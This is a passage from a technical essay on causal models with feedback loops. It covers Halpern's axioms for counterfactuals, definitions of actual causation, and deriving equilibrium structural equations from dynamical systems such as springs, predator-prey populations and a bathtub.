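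Ferradini and colleagues call this model *averagely uniquely solvable* because the average number of solutions, weighted by the probability of the noise, is exactly one (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0). They prove that the usual formula for acyclic models, which multiplies together the probability of each variable given its parents, still works for exactly these models. Here Ann always matches Bob, and Bob goes with probability 1/2 whatever Ann does, so "both go" and "neither goes" each get 1 × 1/2, and the total is 1. In the model with Bob's job, the products add up to 3/2 and need rescaling.

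Having one solution on average does not guarantee that the noise keeps its original distribution, as the coin that always lands on 0 shows. Independent noise sources can even become dependent. In another of the paper's examples, two independent coins feed into a loop that has solutions only when the coins agree, so the rule makes them perfectly correlated. The paper's graph test for independence, p-separation, allows for such correlations.

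The rule makes sense when someone actually discards the runs in which the loop fails to close, or if consistency itself selects what happens, as in some physicists' models of time loops. For a work rota or the weather, I would keep the noise fixed and report bounds, unless there is evidence about how the system reaches one solution.

### Pushing a variable instead of fixing it

The three-variable model in the previous section (X2 = X3 + X4, X3 = −X4 and X4 = X2) has no solution when X3 is fixed at 1, but it may have one under a gentler intervention.

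Saha studies *shift-scale interventions*, which replace an equation X = f(…) with X = a·f(…) + b. If X is the dose of a drug, setting a = 1.2 and b = 0 would raise everyone's dose by 20 percent, but the dose would still depend on its usual causes. Setting a = 0 gives the hard intervention do(X=b).

In the three-variable model, the new equation is X3 = −aX4 + b. The other two equations can hold together only if X3 = 0, so X4 = b/a. With a = 1 and b = 1, the unique solution is (1, 0, 1). The intervention pushes X3 up by 1, but X3 stays at 0 and the other two variables change instead. As a approaches 0, X4 grows without limit, and at a = 0 there is no solution. The gentler intervention has a definite result, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if X3 were held at 1.

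Saha guarantees a unique answer with the contraction condition from the previous section. In symbols, it requires that for some κ below 1,

‖f(x, e) − f(y, e)‖ ≤ κ‖x − y‖

for all assignments x and y and every noise value e. If no scale factor is larger than 1 in absolute value, the equations are still a contraction after the intervention. Every counterfactual then has exactly one answer, even after several such interventions in a row. Larger factors are also safe as long as the largest one times κ is below 1.

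In Saha's example, consumption is C = 0.5I + 1 + E_C and income is I = 0.4C + 0.5 + E_I. A household with C = 1.5 and I = 1 has noise terms E_C = 0 and E_I = −0.1. If a reform multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1, and the noise terms stay the same, solving the new equations gives C ≈ 1.98 and I ≈ 1.95.

The largest coefficient is 0.5, so κ = 0.5 and the theorem covers scale factors below 2. But among positive scale factors on income, only exactly 5 leaves the model without a unique solution, because the effects around the loop then multiply to 1. Saha acknowledges that many real feedback systems have a unique equilibrium without being contractions everywhere. The theorem also does not help with Ann and Bob, because a contraction already has a unique solution.

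### When nothing satisfies the equations

If a model has no solution, the simplest explanation is that it is wrong. *The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment* (Ascari and Mavroeidis, 2020) shows that standard models of the economy can have no solution. Straight supply and demand lines always cross unless they are parallel. But interest rates in these models can't fall below zero, which bends one of the lines, and after a bad enough shock the lines may not meet.

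Ascari and Mavroeidis show that assuming such shocks never happen has awkward consequences. When there are several shocks, the permitted size of one depends on the others, so they can't be independent. The restricted model also tends to have many solutions, up to 2^k of the simplest kind if the shocks can take k values. *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022) adds that the permitted range depends on the past state of the economy, which makes it hard to interpret. Ascari and Mavroeidis suggest changing the model instead, to include the other things a central bank can do when it can't cut rates. This seems better to me, since people especially want a prediction when a shock is severe.

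Alternatively, the equations may be right and the intervention impossible, as with the atom flows in the previous section. An experimenter who tries to hold X3 at 1 in the three-variable model will either fail or break one of the other two mechanisms, and we can't determine from the model which one would break.

The equations may also describe how each variable responds to the others in a system that never settles. Suppose Ann goes to the party if Bob went the evening before, and Bob goes if Ann stayed away the evening before. They go through all four combinations of going and staying away, then start again. *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) uses the long-run average, which always exists. Here it gives each combination a probability of 1/4, although none of the four satisfies both equations. But the average depends on the order in which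 the variables respond. Ann and Bob are at the party together on one evening in four if both react to the previous evening, but never if Bob waits to see what Ann does that evening.

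## Which rules of counterfactual reasoning hold in models with loops?

We can sometimes infer the result of one intervention from the results of others, without knowing a model's equations. Suppose that fixing a pupil's encouragement at 1 leads to 0.5 units of homework and a score of 0.9. Then fixing both encouragement at 1 and homework at 0.5 should also lead to a score of 0.9, because homework would have been 0.5 anyway.

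Logicians try to find a short list of such rules from which all the others follow, called an axiomatisation. It consists of axioms, which we accept without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Here the only such rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". An axiomatisation is *sound* for a class of models if every statement we can derive is true in every model in the class, and *complete* if we can derive every statement that is true in every model in the class.

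David Galles and Judea Pearl introduced the main axioms in the late 1990s, and proved them complete for models whose variables have a fixed, known causal order. In the 2000 paper, Halpern extends this result to three classes, each wider than the one before:

1. acyclic models
2. models with exactly one solution after every intervention, for every value of the noise
3. all models, including those with several solutions or none.

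Halpern assumes finitely many variables, usually with finitely many values each. The second class is then essentially that of the simple models described earlier.

### Effectiveness, composition and reversibility

Y_x is the value of Y after do(X=x), with the noise held fixed. X can be one variable, several variables fixed at once, or none. In the first two classes, Y_x is always a single value.

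*Effectiveness* is the rule X_xw = x. If we set homework to 2, homework is 2, whatever else we set at the same time.

*Composition* is the rule behind the opening example. Under this rule, forcing a variable to take the value it would have taken anyway does not change the others. Formally, if W_x = w and Y_x = y, then Y_xw = y.

A less obvious rule is *reversibility*, which states that if Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y. Take the model X = 0.5Y + 1, Y = 0.5X. Fixing X at 4/3 gives Y = 2/3, and fixing Y at 2/3 gives X = 4/3. By the rule, X and Y also have these values without any intervention, and solving the two equations confirms this. If we instead fix X at 2, Y is 1, but fixing Y at 1 gives X = 1.5 rather than 2, so the rule doesn't apply.

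We can prove reversibility by comparing the two interventions. Fixing W at w gives an assignment that satisfies every equation except perhaps the one for W, and fixing Y at y gives an assignment that satisfies every equation except perhaps the one for Y. Both assignments also solve the model in which we fix W and Y together. That model has only one solution, so the two assignments are the same and satisfy all the equations.

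Y and W have to be different variables. Galles and Pearl left out this condition, as did Halpern at first. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, points out that if Y and W were the same variable, effectiveness would make both premises true, and we could "prove" that any variable has any value.

In an acyclic model, reversibility follows from the other rules. One of the two variables, say W, comes first in the order. Fixing Y then can't change W, so W_x is the same as W_xy, which is w. Composition then implies that Y_x is the same as Y_xw, which is y. This argument fails when W and Y belong to a loop, because neither comes first, so reversibility has to be a separate axiom.

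It is a strong assumption. Suppose that making Ann go to the party would make Bob go, and making Bob go would make Ann go. In a model of the second class, it follows that both of them go. But in reality, both could stay at home. The equations X = Y, Y = X allow this, but they also allow both to go, so they belong to the third class.

### Why acyclicity needs many axioms

To state in this language that a model has no loops, Halpern defines what it means for one variable to *affect* another: for some values of the noise, and with some of the other variables fixed, changing the first changes the second. In an acyclic model, two variables can't affect each other. But this condition alone doesn't rule out loops, as Halpern shows with three variables that can each be 0, 1 or 2:

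- X0 = 2 if X1 = 1, and 0 otherwise
- X1 = 2 if X2 = 1, and 0 otherwise
- X2 = 2 if X0 = 1, and 0 otherwise

No equation produces a 1, so without an intervention all three variables are 0. If we set X1 to 1, X0 becomes 2. But X2 reacts only when X0 is 1, so it stays at 0 and the effect stops after one step. X1 therefore affects X0, X0 affects X2, and X2 affects X1, although no two of them affect each other. The model has exactly one solution after every intervention, so it also satisfies composition, effectiveness and reversibility.

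The same construction works with any larger number of variables. Halpern therefore needs a separate axiom for each cycle length, stating that if X0 affects X1, X1 affects X2, and so on up to Xk, then Xk does not affect X0.

### "In all solutions" and "in some solution"

The notation Y_x makes no sense if Y has different values in different solutions, so for the third class, Halpern borrows two operators from dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. The box, [X←x]φ, means that φ is true in *all* solutions after do(X=x). The diamond, ⟨X←x⟩φ, means that φ is true in *at least one*. The diamond is shorthand for "it is not the case that φ is false in all solutions".

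When there is exactly one solution, the two operators agree. They come apart for the two party models from the first section, in which Ann always does what Bob does:

| Statement | Bob copies Ann (two solutions) | Bob avoids Ann (no solution) |
|---|---|---|
| In all solutions, Ann goes | false | true |
| In all solutions, Ann stays at home | false | true |
| In all solutions, Ann goes or stays at home | true | true |
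| In some solution, Ann goes | true | false |
| In some solution, Ann stays at home | true | false |

If Bob copies Ann, she goes or stays at home in every solution, but she goes in some and stays at home in others. If Bob avoids Ann, there are no solutions, so every statement is vacuously true in all of them. To express that Ann definitely goes, we need both operators, one to state that there is at least one solution and the other to state that Ann goes in all solutions.

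Galles and Pearl's language had neither operator. Halpern notes that it also lacked "or" and "not". Some of their axioms can't be stated without these words, including the axiom that a variable must have one of its possible values.

Halpern uses the diamond to restate composition in a form that holds in all models. If some solution after do(X=x) has W = w and makes φ true, then some solution after do(X=x, W=w) also makes φ true. The original solution remains a solution when we also fix W at w, but there may be new ones, as happened in the second section when we fixed X3 at 0.

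Composition can fail if we replace "some" with "all", although Halpern remarks in passing that it still holds for all models. When Bob avoids Ann, the model has no solutions, so it is trivially true that Ann goes in all solutions and that Bob does too. The "all" version would then imply that if someone makes Ann go, Bob also goes, but he stays at home. Halpern's error doesn't affect the axiomatisation, which uses the version with "some".

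Reversibility needs a further change, because the solutions under the two interventions must also agree on every other variable. Suppose that Carl and Dana copy each other, Ann goes exactly when Carl stays at home, and Bob goes exactly when Carl goes. If we make Bob go, there is a solution in which Carl and Dana stay at home and Ann goes. If we make Ann go, there is a solution in which Carl, Dana and Bob go. Yet without an intervention Ann and Bob never go together, since Carl would have to both go and stay at home. The inference fails because Carl and Dana do different things in the two solutions.

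Another axiom for this class is that fixing all the variables except one leaves exactly one solution. It holds because each equation gives its variable a single value once all the other variables have values.

### What the theorems establish

For the second class, Halpern proves that composition, effectiveness and reversibility are complete together with ordinary propositional logic and two axioms that give each variable exactly one value. For acyclic models, the axioms that rule out circles replace reversibility. For all models, the versions with boxes and diamonds are complete together with standard axioms for such operators. Halpern did not find a complete list for all models in the simpler language, and doesn't think it is worth looking for, since that language can't express the difference between "all" and "some".

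The proof for the second class starts from any consistent set of statements and builds a model that makes them true. It first enlarges the set until no other statement can be added without contradiction. The enlarged set then contains a value for each variable under every intervention that fixes all the others, and these values define that variable's equation. Halpern shows that the equations also agree with the set for interventions that fix fewer variables, fixing one fewer at each step. Composition guarantees that the expected solution exists. Reversibility guarantees that it is the only one, because a second solution would imply a statement that contradicts the set.

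If the variables and their values are fixed in advance, a computer can decide whether a given statement is true in some model in time proportional to the statement's length. This result is of limited use because the method checks every possible model, and their number, though fixed, is enormous. If the list of variables is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete for acyclic models, like satisfiability in propositional logic. For the other two classes, Halpern proves only that the problem is at least as hard (NP-hard), and believes that it is no harder.

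In the third class, whether a statement can be true may depend on variables it doesn't mention. For example, the claim that if Ann stays at home, Bob goes in one solution and stays at home in another can't be true in a model of only Ann and Bob, because Bob's equation gives one answer once Ann's action is fixed. It can be true if the model also includes Carl, and Bob and Carl copy each other whenever Ann stays at home. In the first two classes, we only need to consider the variables in the statement.

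### Closest worlds

Before Pearl, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed that "if A were true, B would be true" means roughly that B is true in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A is true. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest, while Stalnaker required a single closest world. Galles and Pearl claimed that acyclic causal models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's account.

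Halpern shows that this is true only if we restrict Lewis's worlds as well, so that the variables have an order and fixing a later variable never changes an earlier one in the closest world. With this restriction, exactly the same statements are valid in both frameworks. To match an acyclic model, we arrange the worlds so that the closest one with X = x is the model's solution after do(X=x).

Without the restriction, closest worlds can violate reversibility. Halpern's example has three variables, but two are enough. Suppose Ann and Bob both stay at home, the closest alternative is a world where both go, and worlds where only one goes are further away. Then if Ann went, Bob would go, and if Bob went, Ann would go, yet neither goes. No model in the second class can describe this couple.

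One might conclude that causal models in the second class obey all of Lewis's rules and reversibility as well. Galles and Pearl's argument would imply this, but Halpern found a counterexample with three variables. In terms of the party:

- Ann goes exactly if Carl goes and Bob doesn't.
- Bob goes exactly if Ann goes and Carl doesn't.
- Carl goes exactly if Bob goes and Ann doesn't.

The only solution is that everyone stays at home, and every intervention also leaves exactly one solution. If we make Ann go, Carl stays at home, so Bob goes. If we make Bob go, Ann stays at home, so Carl goes. If we make Carl go, Bob stays at home, so Ann goes.

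No ordering of worlds by closeness can give these three answers. If Ann goes in a closest world in which at least one of the three goes, then that world is also a closest world in which Ann goes, so Bob goes too and Carl doesn't. But since Bob goes, it is also a closest world in which Bob goes, so Carl must go, which is a contradiction. Starting with Bob or Carl leads to the same result.

The argument considers what would happen if Ann *or* Bob *or* Carl went. Interventions can't express this, because do(X=x) sets particular variables to particular values. Galles and Pearl had therefore dismissed one of Lewis's axioms, which has "or" in its if-clause, as irrelevant to causal models. But a proof can use such an axiom to reach a conclusion with no "or" in any if-clause, as this argument does.

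Interventions are difficult to extend to suppositions containing "or". Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, defines "had X been x1 or x2" by shifting probability between possible worlds, which is called imaging. Briggs proposes instead that B would hold under "A or A′" exactly if it would hold under A, under A′, and under both together. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, see no clear justification for this rule.

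The philosophers Jiji Zhang, Wai-yin Lam and Rafael De Clercq object to Pearl's logic itself. In Lewis's terms, one event depends on another if both happen and the first would not have happened without the second. Reversibility rules out two distinct events depending on each other in this way, but it allows longer circles. The three guests form such a circle, since Bob wouldn't have stayed at home if Ann hadn't, and so on round to Ann. Zhang, Lam and De Clercq argue that if events can't depend on each other in a circle, the logic is too weak, because it allows circles of three, and that if they can, it is too strong, because it excludes circles of two for no obvious reason.

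Halpern takes the result as further evidence that cyclic models in the second class are not good models of causality, and knows of no interesting real situation that they capture. I think the row of masses joined by springs is one, though the masses have continuous positions and Halpern's variables have finitely many values. The springs also fit Lewis's framework. When we hold some of the masses in place, the others settle where the springs store the least energy, so we can treat worlds with less stored energy as closer. This supports Halpern's other suggestion that the cyclic models which arise in practice may be ones we can represent using closest worlds.

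Halpern also reports that Zhang has made some progress in identifying these models. Zhang's first condition is that the equations have at least one solution. The second is that if a solution already has Y = y, then fixing Y at y creates no new solutions, with or without other interventions in place. The couple X = Y, Y = X meets both conditions. The three-variable model from the second section fails the second because fixing X3 at 0 adds solutions. The conditions are necessary for a translation into closest worlds but not sufficient, since the three guests also meet them.

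### Models without equations

Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, remove the equations. Their generalised models list the possible outcomes of each allowed intervention, and the only rule they must obey is effectiveness. Such a model can describe the couple who stay at home but would follow each other. With no intervention, the only outcome is that both stay at home, and if someone makes either of them go, both go. Since this violates reversibility, no equations for Ann and Bob alone could produce it. But these models have no graph, so graph-based methods don't apply.

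These models are mainly meant to handle infinitely many variables, such as the state of a system at every moment. A model with infinitely many variables may not have a unique solution even if it has no loops. For example, suppose each variable is 0 or 1, and X1 = X2, X2 = X3, and so on forever. No variable depends on itself, but there are two solutions, all zeros and all ones, because no variable's value can be worked out without first knowing the next one's.

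*Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2021) shows that if there are finitely many variables and values, and every intervention is allowed, the generalised models that satisfy Halpern's axioms for the third class are exactly those that equations can produce. If some interventions are forbidden, a model can satisfy all the axioms even though no equations would give its outcomes. Halpern's completeness theorem for all models therefore depends on every intervention being allowed.

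### What actually caused an event in a loop?

Courts and historians more often want to know what caused an event than what would happen in a hypothetical case. In an example from Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, although Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* handles this by letting us hold other facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle would have stayed intact if Suzy hadn't thrown.

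Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, work with acyclic models but extend the definition to cyclic ones in an appendix. The noise may no longer determine what happened, so they also specify which solution is the actual one. X = x is then an actual cause of an outcome if four conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both occur in the actual solution.
2. We can change X, and perhaps set some other variables, so that the outcome fails in *some* solution.
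3. If we return X to x but keep those other settings, the outcome occurs in *all* solutions, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
4. No smaller part of the cause would do.

Halpern and Pearl call this the most natural generalisation, but they had not checked whether it gives the expected results on examples, partly because all the standard examples are easiest to model without loops.

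Suppose Ann goes out exactly when Bob does, and Bob exactly when Ann does (X = Y, Y = X), and that both went out. If we make Ann stay at home, Bob stays at home, and if we make her go, he goes. Ann's going is therefore an actual cause of Bob's going, and by the same argument Bob's going is an actual cause of Ann's. But these two causes don't explain why both went rather than neither.

The word "all" in the third condition helps exclude people who have no influence. Suppose that Emma also went, but does not influence the other two. If we make her stay at home, there is a solution in which Bob stays at home, so she meets the second condition. She fails the third, because Bob may also stay at home when she goes.

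The appendix's definition of a cause in cyclic models has a gap, however. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In fact A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. If we imagine that B shot and C didn't, the prisoner's death depends on A, so A's loading the gun would count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's main definition avoids this by also requiring the outcome to occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we change only C's action, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is not a cause. The cyclic definition omits this requirement and so wrongly counts it as one, even though the same appendix describes the fix.

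Halpern and Pass give a more general definition of causation that requires only some account of counterfactuals. Roughly, A caused B if both are true and, for some true statement C, B would have been false if C had been true and A false. A must also be minimal, meaning that no weaker statement would meet these conditions. With suitable limits on which statements can serve as C, this definition matches the current version of Halpern and Pearl's definition in acyclic models and in the closest-world structures that correspond to them.

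Halpern and Pass consider only acyclic causal models, and their definition of a cause needs care if we apply it to models with loops. Suppose that Ann always copies Bob, while Bob copies her on Saturdays and does the opposite on other days. If it hadn't been Saturday, the equations would have had no solution. If "B would have been false" means that B is false in all solutions, it is trivially true for every B when there are no solutions. The fact that it was Saturday then becomes a cause of everything that happened that day, including the weather. Halpern and Pearl's second condition avoids this because it requires at least one solution in which the outcome doesn't occur.

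## What does a loop mean in a system that changes over time?

People who draw a loop between two variables, X and Y, usually mean that X affects Y a moment later, and Y then affects X a moment after that. Few believe that each causes the other at the same instant. On this common view, a cyclic model summarises a longer process that has no loops, and the model's solution gives the values at which that process settles.

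### Unrolling the loop

The model X = 0.5Y + 1, Y = 0.5X has the solution X = 4/3, Y = 2/3. To turn it into a process, we give each variable a separate copy at every time step:

- X at step t+1 = 0.5 × (Y at step t) + 1
- Y at step t+1 = 0.5 × (X at step t)

Every arrow now runs from one step to the next, so the unrolled model is acyclic and we can compute its values in order. The values approach 4/3 and 2/3 from any starting point because each trip round the loop cuts the remaining error to a quarter.

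In the unrolled model, do(X=2) means replacing the equation for X at *every* step. Y then moves to 1 and stays there, as the cyclic model predicts. If someone sets X to 2 at only one step, both variables drift back to their old values, so the cyclic model describes only lasting interventions. The noise must also stay constant over time, because the variables never settle if new noise arrives at every step.

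*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) notes that several earlier researchers read cyclic equations as update rules of this kind. Mooij and his colleagues prefer to start from a continuous-time process and derive the equations from it, because quite different processes can lead to the same equations.

The model X = 3 − 2Y, Y = X has only one solution, (1, 1). If we start at (0, 0) and repeatedly update both variables at the same time, we get (3, 0), (3, 3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3), (9, −3) and so on, with swings that keep growing. If each variable instead moves smoothly towards the value its equation gives, at a speed equal to the remaining gap, the system settles at (1, 1) from any start. Its equations are then x′ = 3 − 2y − x and y′ = x − y, where x′ and y′ are the rates of change of x and y. Both processes have the same cyclic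 model, so we can't tell from the model's equations alone whether the system settles.

### From rates of change to structural equations

The derivation by Mooij and colleagues has three steps:

1. Write down each variable's rate of change as a function of the variables.
2. Set all the rates to zero, since nothing changes at rest, and label each equation with the variable whose rate it came from.
3. Solve each equation for the variable on its label.

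For example, setting x′ to zero in x′ = −x + 0.5y + 1 gives 0 = −x + 0.5y + 1. We label this equation x, so we solve it for x and get X = 0.5Y + 1. Without the label, we could also solve it for y and get Y = 2X − 2, and we wouldn't know which equation do(X=2) should replace.

An intervention on the process itself holds a variable at a constant value from the start onward. Mooij and colleagues imagine a controller that pushes the variable x towards a target ξ by adding κ(ξ − x) to its rate of change. As κ grows without limit, this term dominates every other influence on x, and the variable's equilibrium equation becomes X = ξ, which is the same replacement that the do-operator makes.

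Intervening on the process and then deriving an SCM provably gives the same model as deriving the SCM first and then intervening. This requires that, for each variable, the system settles into one state from any starting point when we hold fixed the other variables in that variable's equation, and perhaps some more. If the system also settles into a single state under the intervention we care about, that state is the SCM's solution.

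The row of masses joined by springs, from the second section, is their main example. Each mass feels a pull from the spring on either side, and friction slows it down. At rest the pulls balance, which gives

position = (aL + bR) / (a + b),

where a and b are the stiffnesses of the springs on the mass's left and right, and L and R are the positions of the mass at which the left and the right spring would have their natural lengths. With identical springs, this reduces to the halfway rule from the second section. The masses' weights and the friction have dropped out, because they affect how quickly the masses settle but not where.

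The second step runs into a problem because a position's rate of change is momentum divided by mass. The equation labelled "position" therefore only requires momentum to be zero, and we can't solve it for position. Mooij and colleagues get around this by treating each mass's position and momentum as one variable. *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems* (Bongers, Blom and Mooij, 2018) allows equations that contain accelerations, which avoids having to ask whether position causes velocity or the reverse.

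### A solution that the system never reaches

In the process x′ = −x + 2y, y′ = −y + x, setting the rates to zero gives X = 2Y and Y = X, whose only solution is (0, 0). But if the process starts at (1, 1), x begins to rise, y follows, and both grow forever. The matrix of coefficients has the eigenvalues √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 and −√2 − 1 ≈ −2.41. Because the first is positive, deviations from (0, 0) eventually grow like e^(0.41t), unless the process starts on the line x = −√2·y, in which case it returns to (0, 0).

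This SCM is simple in the sense of the second section, with exactly one solution after every intervention. Having a unique solution and settling into it are therefore separate properties. The SCM's prediction fails only when no intervention breaks the loop. If we hold X at 1, for example, Y settles at 1, as the SCM predicts.

Solving the equilibrium equations can even give the wrong direction for an effect. Suppose the system is at rest at (0, 0) and we add a constant upward push u to the rate of change of x. The system moves up and never stops. But the equations become X = 2Y + u and Y = X, which give X = −u, as if the push lowered X. The solution X2 = −10 in the second section, where effects grow each time they go round the loop, has the same flaw if the variables adjust in this way.

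A system can also fail to reach a solution because it cycles around it. In the standard Lotka–Volterra model of rabbits (r) and wolves (w), with all constants set to 1, the rabbit population changes at the rate r(1 − w) and the wolf population at the rate w(r − 1). Both rates are zero at (0, 0) and at (1, 1). From any other start with both species present, the populations cycle around (1, 1) forever.

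If a warden holds the wolves at 0.5, the rabbits multiply without limit, because there are too few wolves to hold them back. The equilibrium model wrongly predicts that the rabbits die out, because their equation becomes 0 = 0.5r, whose only solution is r = 0. Mooij and colleagues make this mistake when they call zero rabbits the stable state for every number of wolves except the one that exactly balances the births. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) gives the correct result: the rabbits die out if the wolves are held above 1, have no resting state if the wolves are held below 1, and stay at their starting number if the wolves are held at exactly 1.

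### When the start decides the outcome

Two equal water tanks joined by a pipe at the bottom are a simpler case of the same kind. If x and y are the water levels, then x′ = y − x and y′ = x − y. No water enters or leaves, so x + y stays constant, and both levels end up at the average of their starting values. From (0, 2) they settle at (1, 1), and from (0, 6) they settle at (3, 3).

The SCM for the tanks is X = Y, Y = X, which every pair of equal numbers solves. Bongers, Blom and Mooij allow this by dropping the requirement of a single resting state. They prove that, under mild conditions, any state in which the process settles is a solution of the SCM. Conversely, every solution is a resting state, because a system that starts there stays there. The SCM thus describes the possible resting states, including unstable ones, but not how the system reaches one of them.

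If we know how the starting levels vary, we also know how often each solution occurs. We lacked this kind of evidence in the third section, where we had to choose a rule for weighting the solutions. Nothing about the tanks gives us a reason to weight their solutions equally.

Blom, Bongers and Mooij prove that, for a common chemical reaction, adding the starting levels to the SCM as noise can't work. The tanks illustrate their argument. If we hold Y at 3, X ends at 3 wherever it started, so the equation for X has to be X = Y. By the same reasoning, the equation for Y has to be Y = X. Neither equation includes the starting levels, yet the outcome depends on them when nobody intervenes, so no SCM for the two levels is correct in every case.

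In one example, an enzyme binds to a substrate, turns it into a product and becomes free again. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out. The total amount of enzyme, free and bound, stays constant at T. If all the rate constants are 1 and T is greater than 1, the bound enzyme settles at 1, the free enzyme at T − 1 and the substrate at 2/(T − 1). A structural causal model (SCM) of the substrate, free enzyme and product, with T as an input, works as long as nobody intervenes on the bound enzyme. SCMs fail here when they are required to give correct answers for every intervention.

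To meet that demand, Blom, Bongers and Mooij propose *causal constraints models*. Each constraint is an equation together with a list of the interventions under which it holds. The tanks need two:

| Constraint | When it holds |
|---|---|
| X = Y | unless someone fixes both levels |
| X + Y = the starting total | only if nobody fixes either level |

Without an intervention, both constraints hold and give the average. Under do(X=3), only the first remains, so Y = 3.

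Causal constraints models can also express laws that no intervention suspends. At a fixed volume, an ideal gas's pressure is proportional to its temperature. An SCM needs one copy of this law as the equation for pressure and another as the equation for temperature. Fixing both variables removes both copies, so the SCM allows combinations of pressure and temperature that the gas could not have. A causal constraints model keeps the law, so it correctly has no solution for those combinations.

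With this freedom, the models can become little more than lists of the outcome of each intervention. Blom, Bongers and Mooij prove that every process that follows a unique path from each starting point has a causal constraints model, but the one in their proof contains a separate constraint for each set of variables someone might fix. They also had no graph for these models. In their other paper, they describe the approach as apparently too flexible in general.

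### Three ways to set the depth of a bathtub

The strongest objection to cyclic SCMs of systems at equilibrium is that fixing a variable can have more than one meaning.

Water runs into a bathtub from a tap and out through an open drain. Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon studied this system in 1994, and Mooij uses a simplified version in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*. At equilibrium, three equations hold:

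- f1: outflow = inflow
- f2: outflow = drain area × √pressure
- f3: pressure = gravity × depth

If the inflow is 2 and the drain area and gravity are both 1, then the outflow is 2, the pressure is 4, and the depth is 4.

Now someone wants the depth to be 1. Mooij describes three ways to do it, each of which replaces a different equation with "depth = 1":

| What the person does | Replaces | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
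|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the tub down to height 1, so that the surplus spills over the edge | f1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disables the drain and, once the water reaches height 1, diverts the inflow to the outflow | f2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seals the tub at height 1 and keeps it completely full | f3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In the sealed tub, pressure builds up until water drains as fast as it flows in. The notation do(depth = 1) fits all three procedures, but an SCM has only one equation for depth, so it can represent at most one of them.

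A defender of SCMs could reply that only the first person, who cuts the tub, simply sets the depth. The process behind the equations has three mechanisms: depth rises at a rate that depends on inflow minus outflow, pressure depends on depth, and outflow depends on pressure. Cutting the tub overrides the first mechanism and leaves the other two unchanged. Sealing the tub also changes where the pressure comes from, and diverting the water also changes how it leaves.

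This is a good reply for anyone who knows the process. Mooij and colleagues would then label f1 with depth, and do(depth = 1) would mean cutting the tub. But depth doesn't appear in f1, so nobody could guess the label from the three equations at rest. A plumber might well want to predict what happens when someone seals the tub, which changes only one of those equations.

### Simon's causal ordering and bipartite models

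Simon's 1953 method needs only the equations and a list of the exogenous variables. In its modern form, it starts by pairing each equation with a different endogenous variable that appears in it. In the bathtub, the only endogenous variable in f1 is the outflow, so we pair those two. That leaves pressure for f2 and depth for f3. We solve f1 for the outflow, use the result to solve f2 for the pressure, and then solve f3 for the depth, so the causal order is outflow → pressure → depth.

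When more than one pairing is possible, the equations and variables that could be paired differently form a cluster, which we have to solve all at once. In a simple market where supply equals demand and both depend on the price, all three equations belong to one cluster. The clusters are the same whichever pairing we start from. Simon's original procedure could be very slow on large systems, but in 1995 Pandurang Nayak found an efficient version based on pairings.

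The bathtub's causal order has no loop, although the process behind it does. The order also leads to some correct predictions that are easy to miss. If we double the area of the drain, the outflow remains 2, while the pressure and the depth both fall from 4 to 1. If we take the tub to a planet with half the gravity, only the depth changes, from 4 to 8.

For interventions on depth, however, the order is correct only for the sealed tub. Depth comes last in the order, so changing it should affect nothing else, but cutting the tub lowers the pressure and the outflow. Cutting the tub reverses the order, because we then have to solve for depth first, then pressure, then outflow.

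Mooij's *bipartite* models include both equations and variables as nodes in the graph, with a line joining each variable to the equations it appears in. An intervention must specify the equation it replaces as well as the variable and its value, as in do(f1: depth = 1). This notation comes from *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020), by Blom, van Diepen and Mooij. They found that for some models, a graph of the variables alone can't unambiguously show both the independencies and the effects of interventions. Mooij's graph shows both, with a test called B-separation for finding the independencies.

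With three equations and three variables, there are nine such interventions on the bathtub, and six of them have a solution. We can set the depth through any of the equations, the pressure through f1 or f2, and the outflow only through f1. For example, replacing f2 with "outflow = 1" leaves no solution, because f1 still requires an outflow of 2. Mooij describes a physical procedure for each of the six, some involving pressure relief valves and extra taps, which shows that the notation is more than a mathematical convenience.

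The two tanks also fit this scheme. Suppose the starting total is 2, so the equations are X = Y and X + Y = 2. Replacing the second equation with X = 1.5 gives Y = 1.5, which is what happens if we hold the first tank's level with a tap and an overflow. Replacing the first equation instead gives Y = 0.5, which is what happens if we pump water from one tank to the other. The drawback is that users have to know which mechanism they are overriding, which the phrase "set X to 1.5" doesn't specify.

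### Should we keep time in the model?

Another response is to stop using equilibrium models for causal questions. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) compares two operations on a model: intervening on a variable and letting the system reach equilibrium. Dash argues that causal reasoning with the equilibrium model goes wrong if the result depends on the order of these operations. *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005) continues this work.

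In the bathtub, the result depends on whether we intervene before or after the system settles. If we hold the depth at 1 and then let everything else settle, we get (1, 1, 1). If we let the tub settle, work out Simon's causal order and then replace the equation for depth, we get (2, 4, 1). Someone who keeps the depth at 1 by bailing water out will find that the first answer is right. Standard methods for learning causes from data would make the problem worse, because they produce Simon's order when given data from tubs at equilibrium.

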